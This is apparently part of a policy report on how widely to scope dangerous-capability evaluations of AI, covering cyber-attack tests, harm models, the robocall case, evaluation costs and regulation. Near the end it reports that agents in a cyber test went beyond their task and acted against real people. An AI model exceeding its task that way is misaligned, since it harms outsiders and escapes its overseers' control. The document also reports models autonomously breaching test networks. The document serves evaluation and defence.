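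Evaluators can discover some dangerous capabilities without knowing who the attacker is. For example, almost any attacker would want a model that can take over a well-defended network without help. Whether the model causes harm still depends on who has access, what safeguards are running and how good the target's defences are. So a dangerous capability can be a property of a model even when safety is not, which is the best reason to keep testing models by themselves.

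Narayanan and Kapoor want testers to give early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do, rather than ask whether a model can be misused, since the answer is always yes. This approach allows for tests of combined tools. Their example was a system that could automate a whole cyberattack, from reading a target's social media to hiding the evidence. About eighteen months later, Anthropic caught spies using Claude for most of the hands-on work in an intrusion campaign.

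### Three ways to cover more of an attack

Researchers in cybersecurity have gone furthest in widening the scope of their tests. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework bases its tests on what attackers do. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, among other evidence, to choose seven common types of attack, including phishing, malware and the use of zero-days. They then identified the bottleneck stages in these attacks and picked 50 hacking challenges that tested the skills those stages require. The challenges were unpublished, so a model could not have memorised the answers.

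The aim is to estimate how much AI lowers the cost of an attack. Rodriguez and colleagues compare their set of attacks to the basket of goods that economists use to measure inflation. Evaluators could re-estimate the cost of the same attacks as models improve, and change the set when criminals change their methods.

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50 challenges: both of the trivial ones, four of the eight easy ones, four of the 28 medium ones and one of the 12 hard ones. It passed 40% of the tests on avoiding detection and 30% of those on malware development, but only 11% of those on scouting and 6% of those on exploiting software flaws. An evaluation limited to exploiting flaws, the usual focus, would have covered only the area where the model did worst.

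The model is now obsolete, and its scores are not evidence about current models. The challenges measure how often a model succeeds, but the framework is supposed to measure the cost of an attack, so somebody still has to judge how much cheaper an attack becomes when a model can solve 40% of the puzzles for one stage.

Murray and colleagues tried to estimate the harm itself. In December 2025 they published models of nine kinds of cyberattack, each built from the same four quantities:

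yearly damage = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

For each kind of attack, they first estimated these quantities assuming little or no use of AI, then estimated how the quantities would change if AI reached a given score on two hacking benchmarks. Because every estimate was a range, they used a computer to draw values from the ranges many times and produce a spread of possible totals.

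If AI raises all four quantities by 20%, expected damage slightly more than doubles (1.2⁴ ≈ 2.07), but an evaluator who measured only the chance of success would report a 20% increase.

In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time increased the expected damage. None of the four quantities accounted for most of the increase in every model, and AI didn't consistently favour either weak or strong attackers. It seemed to help most with getting into a system, running malicious code there and causing the final damage.

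Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers to make decisions. Nine human experts gave estimates for only one of the nine kinds of attack, and language models playing experts gave estimates on a larger scale. The models' probabilities closely matched the human experts', but the models often predicted smaller increases in quantities such as the number of attackers, and they reported less uncertainty. The method also assumes that a benchmark score is a good guide to what criminals will achieve. Publishing the figures, uncertain as they are, lets other experts identify exactly which ones they dispute.

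The UK AI Security Institute lets a model attempt the attack on a "cyber range", a simulated computer network. The first two ranges were built for the 32-step intrusion into a company network and a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. With the same budget, GPT-4o (released in August 2024) completed an average of 1.7 steps on the company network, and Claude Opus 4.6 (released in February 2026) completed 9.8. By May 2026, Mythos Preview had finished both ranges.

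These networks were small and poorly defended, and the attacker started inside them. The institute therefore spent five months on a harder range, Zero Energy, which it built with the security company SpecterOps. The NCSC reviewed the design. Unlike the earlier ranges, which contained a weak path for models to find, Zero Energy had no deliberate way in and followed many recommended security practices. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AI Security Institute, 2026) gives the results of 1 December, and *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) adds the times and costs.

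| OpenAI model | Runs solved | Median time to solve | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models came up with theories, tested them, and wrote or fixed software when they needed it, which no earlier model had done on the institute's ranges. A single model with ordinary computing tools can evidently do most of the technical work that once required a team.

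The test still left out parts of a real attack. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the institute had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The test also didn't involve choosing a victim or collecting a ransom. Both models solved Zero Energy every time, so it can't show how much harder a network they could have handled. They still differed in time and cost, with the newer model needing about a third as long.

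The three approaches make different choices on each part of the scope.

| | Rodriguez and colleagues | Murray and colleagues | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One model with basic computing tools | A whole attack, estimated from benchmark scores | One model with basic computing tools |
| User | None in the tests, though real attackers guided their selection | Attackers at several levels of skill | None, since the model works alone |
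| Comparison | The cost of each stage without AI | The same attack with little or no AI | Mainly earlier models |
| Steps | The costliest stages, one at a time | Every stage through to the damage, by estimate | A long intrusion from start to finish |

The three approaches complement one another. A cyber range can show that a model is able to carry out an intrusion, but not how many people would use it that way. Murray and colleagues estimate that number, and their estimates would be more reliable if they were based on range results rather than puzzle scores. None of the three approaches includes a human victim who might become suspicious, so they would transfer poorly to fraud. The institute's staged fraud test covered more of the social side, but only as a conversation.

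### The Biden robocall at three scopes

The fake call to New Hampshire voters is a simple example of how much the unit of evaluation matters. Suppose three teams had assessed the danger of such a call in late 2023.

The model-only team asks a voice generator to imitate the president and plays the results to listeners. The team would probably find the imitation convincing, given that a magician made the one used in the real case in 20 minutes for a dollar. It concludes that voice cloning is the threat and recommends that developers block imitations of politicians' voices, which would stop some careless users. But the team never compared the generator with a human impersonator, so it doesn't notice that a determined organiser could use an impersonator instead.

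The model-with-tools team connects the voice generator to a language model and calling software, then tests the system on volunteers. It finds that the system can give each listener a different message and perhaps hold a conversation, which no single impersonator could do for thousands of people. The team reports a larger danger from AI than the model-only team did. Its finding is useful as a forecast, but the actual scheme used neither ability, since every voter heard the same recording.

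The whole-task team follows the plan from the consultant to the voter. It can't telephone real voters with a false message, so it relies on records of earlier robocalls, interviews with phone companies and calls to volunteers. It finds that an organiser can get the recording in several ways, but that any version of the scheme needs a carrier to accept the calls and vouch for the number shown to the voter. It also finds little evidence that the message would change anyone's vote.

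| Unit | Main finding | Recommendation | What the team could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model only | The cloned voice is convincing | Block politicians' voices | A human impersonator would do |
| Model with tools | AI could personalise thousands of calls | Limit automated calling by AI systems | Carriers can stop the calls |
| Whole task | Every version needs a carrier | Check the carrier's customers | AI calls may soon be more persuasive than a recording |

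The whole-task team comes closest to what happened, since the federal regulator got Lingo Telecom to agree to stricter customer checks. It is also the most vulnerable to a change in technology. If it decided in 2023 that the voice was the least important component and stopped testing voice generators, it would be slow to notice when they became able to argue with a doubtful voter.

The best scope also depends on who will act on the answer. A company that sells a voice generator can act within days on a finding about the model alone but has no power over phone carriers, while a telephone regulator has power over the carriers but not the model. An answer meant for one of them can mislead people who take it as an assessment of the whole threat. If a voice company had blocked the president's voice, it could have truthfully reported that its product no longer made this robocall possible, but the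 calls could still have gone ahead.

### What a wide scope costs

An obvious objection to testing combinations is that there are too many. RAND's index of biological AI tools rated 57 in detail. Those 57 make 1,596 pairs and 29,260 groups of three, before anyone adds a language model or varies the user.

Evaluators don't need to test every combination of tools. Goldstein and Sastry list several ways to choose which misuses to examine, including past incidents, expert advice and threat modelling. Rodriguez and colleagues show that choosing from incident records is practical by reducing thousands of cases to seven types of attack. Incident records are biased towards combinations that people have already been caught using. To offset this, Rodriguez and colleagues also considered how severe each type of attack could be and how much AI might help with it.

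Evaluators can save more effort by treating similar products as one component. The nudify trade can use any of several image models, so a test with one good model probably covers the others. Goldstein and Sastry also suggest a safety margin. If a model almost manages a harmful task, evaluators can treat it as capable, assuming somebody will later find the tool or technique that makes up the difference. This replaces many tests with one cautious judgement, though too wide a margin will make harmless models look dangerous.

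Responsibility is harder to assign. If a voice generator, a carrier and a consultant together cause a harm, it isn't clear which of them should have run the test. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their view leaves liability "extremely messy". Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, call this the "many hands problem". One company may supply a model, another may build an agent from it and a third may deploy the agent, and none of them sees everything. *Regulating AI Agents* argues that rules which mainly require each company to disclose information to the next don't solve this problem.

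Developers also have a reason to avoid testing combinations of tools. If a developer builds the most dangerous pipeline it can and the pipeline works, the developer may have to admit that it is selling a component it cannot make safe. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want outsiders to lead such tests, but they warn that outsiders' funders have their own interests.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent auditors examine whole companies, including their security, their internal use of AI and how they make safety decisions. It uses the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion about a whole system drawn from a test of one part. These audits would catch many such errors inside an AI company, but even a perfect audit would not cover outside firms such as phone carriers or DNA suppliers. A government body is better placed to assess those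 firms, because it can ask regulators and police for what they know.

Wide tests are also expensive, mainly because it is hard to design something realistic that remains difficult. Zero Energy took five months to build, and OpenAI's models solved it the first time the institute tried them. Running an existing range costs only a few hundred dollars an attempt. Developers could run narrow tests on every release and wide ones less often, as with the proposal for regular biology trials. Brundage and colleagues add that an assessment should state the assumptions it depends on and lapse when they stop being true. A developer that added a new tool to its model would then have to check whether the last wide test still applied.

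A realistic test can cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute had given agents internet access during a cyber test because a real attacker would have it. In a few runs, the agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. The institute paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. It resumed most of its testing around the beginning of October. An isolated network avoids this danger but removes the outside services that many attacks use.

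Finally, a successful test of a whole pipeline may be too dangerous to publish. Narayanan and Kapoor note that computer-security researchers have long faced this problem and have generally preferred to share attack tools with everyone rather than leave them to criminals. That works reasonably well when a defender can fix the flaw, but it is a poor model for biology, where a published method can't be withdrawn and there may be no quick fix. Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to a company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, and give the public a summary. Outsiders would then have to take much of what they read on trust, which was Schneier's complaint about Anthropic's figures on software flaws.

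### What the rules require

Laws on frontier AI mostly start with how much computing a developer used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", which brings extra duties. California's SB 53 applies to models above 10²⁶, the same general threshold as in President Biden's revoked order. Narayanan and Kapoor call that number arbitrary.

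Any exact number would be somewhat arbitrary, and a developer can at least check this one before anyone has tested the model. But as a measure of danger, a compute threshold has about the narrowest scope possible, because it counts only the computing used to train one model. The AI Security Institute's 59% improvement came from computing used after training, which neither threshold counts. The EU law partly allows for this, because the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold, and one criterion it can consider is the model's access to tools.

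When a law applies, it usually lets the developer decide the scope of the assessment. The threat-actor taxonomy observes that governments have so far mostly required transparency about these risks and seldom prescribed technical measures. SB 53, for example, requires large developers to publish their own approach to catastrophic risks. A company that tests only its bare model can comply if it discloses this, and readers can at least see what it left out.

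The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models is voluntary, but it gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act. Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains little on deliberate misuse of agents, while the code requires extensive measures against it. The code's safety chapter asks developers to consider, as far as they can reasonably foresee, what software people may build a model into and how much computing power will be available when it runs. It also asks them to test the model with tools that match its likely use. In the robocall example, that would require assessing the model together with its tools.

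The duty still falls on the developer of a single model. Gardhouse and colleagues expect rules built around individual models or systems to miss dangers that appear only when people deploy agents. The EU AI Act sets separate, heavier duties for systems it classes as high-risk, but many agents fall outside that class. The EU has also delayed those duties until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

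American lawmakers are considering more direct control over AI. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals in Congress: Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft. All three would set up a regulator within the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations of frontier models and allow the government to block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would station government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models do to others.

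The scope of an evaluation would matter more if a regulator could block models than it does under a transparency law. If the regulator tested models without tools, it could approve one that becomes dangerous with common tools. Testing every model with the strongest tools available might lead it to block one that adds little to what criminals can already download. An evaluator inside a company could see which tools its customers connect to a model, but could not see the banks, carriers and laboratories that the rest of a scheme depends on. None of the three proposals is law, and most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start.
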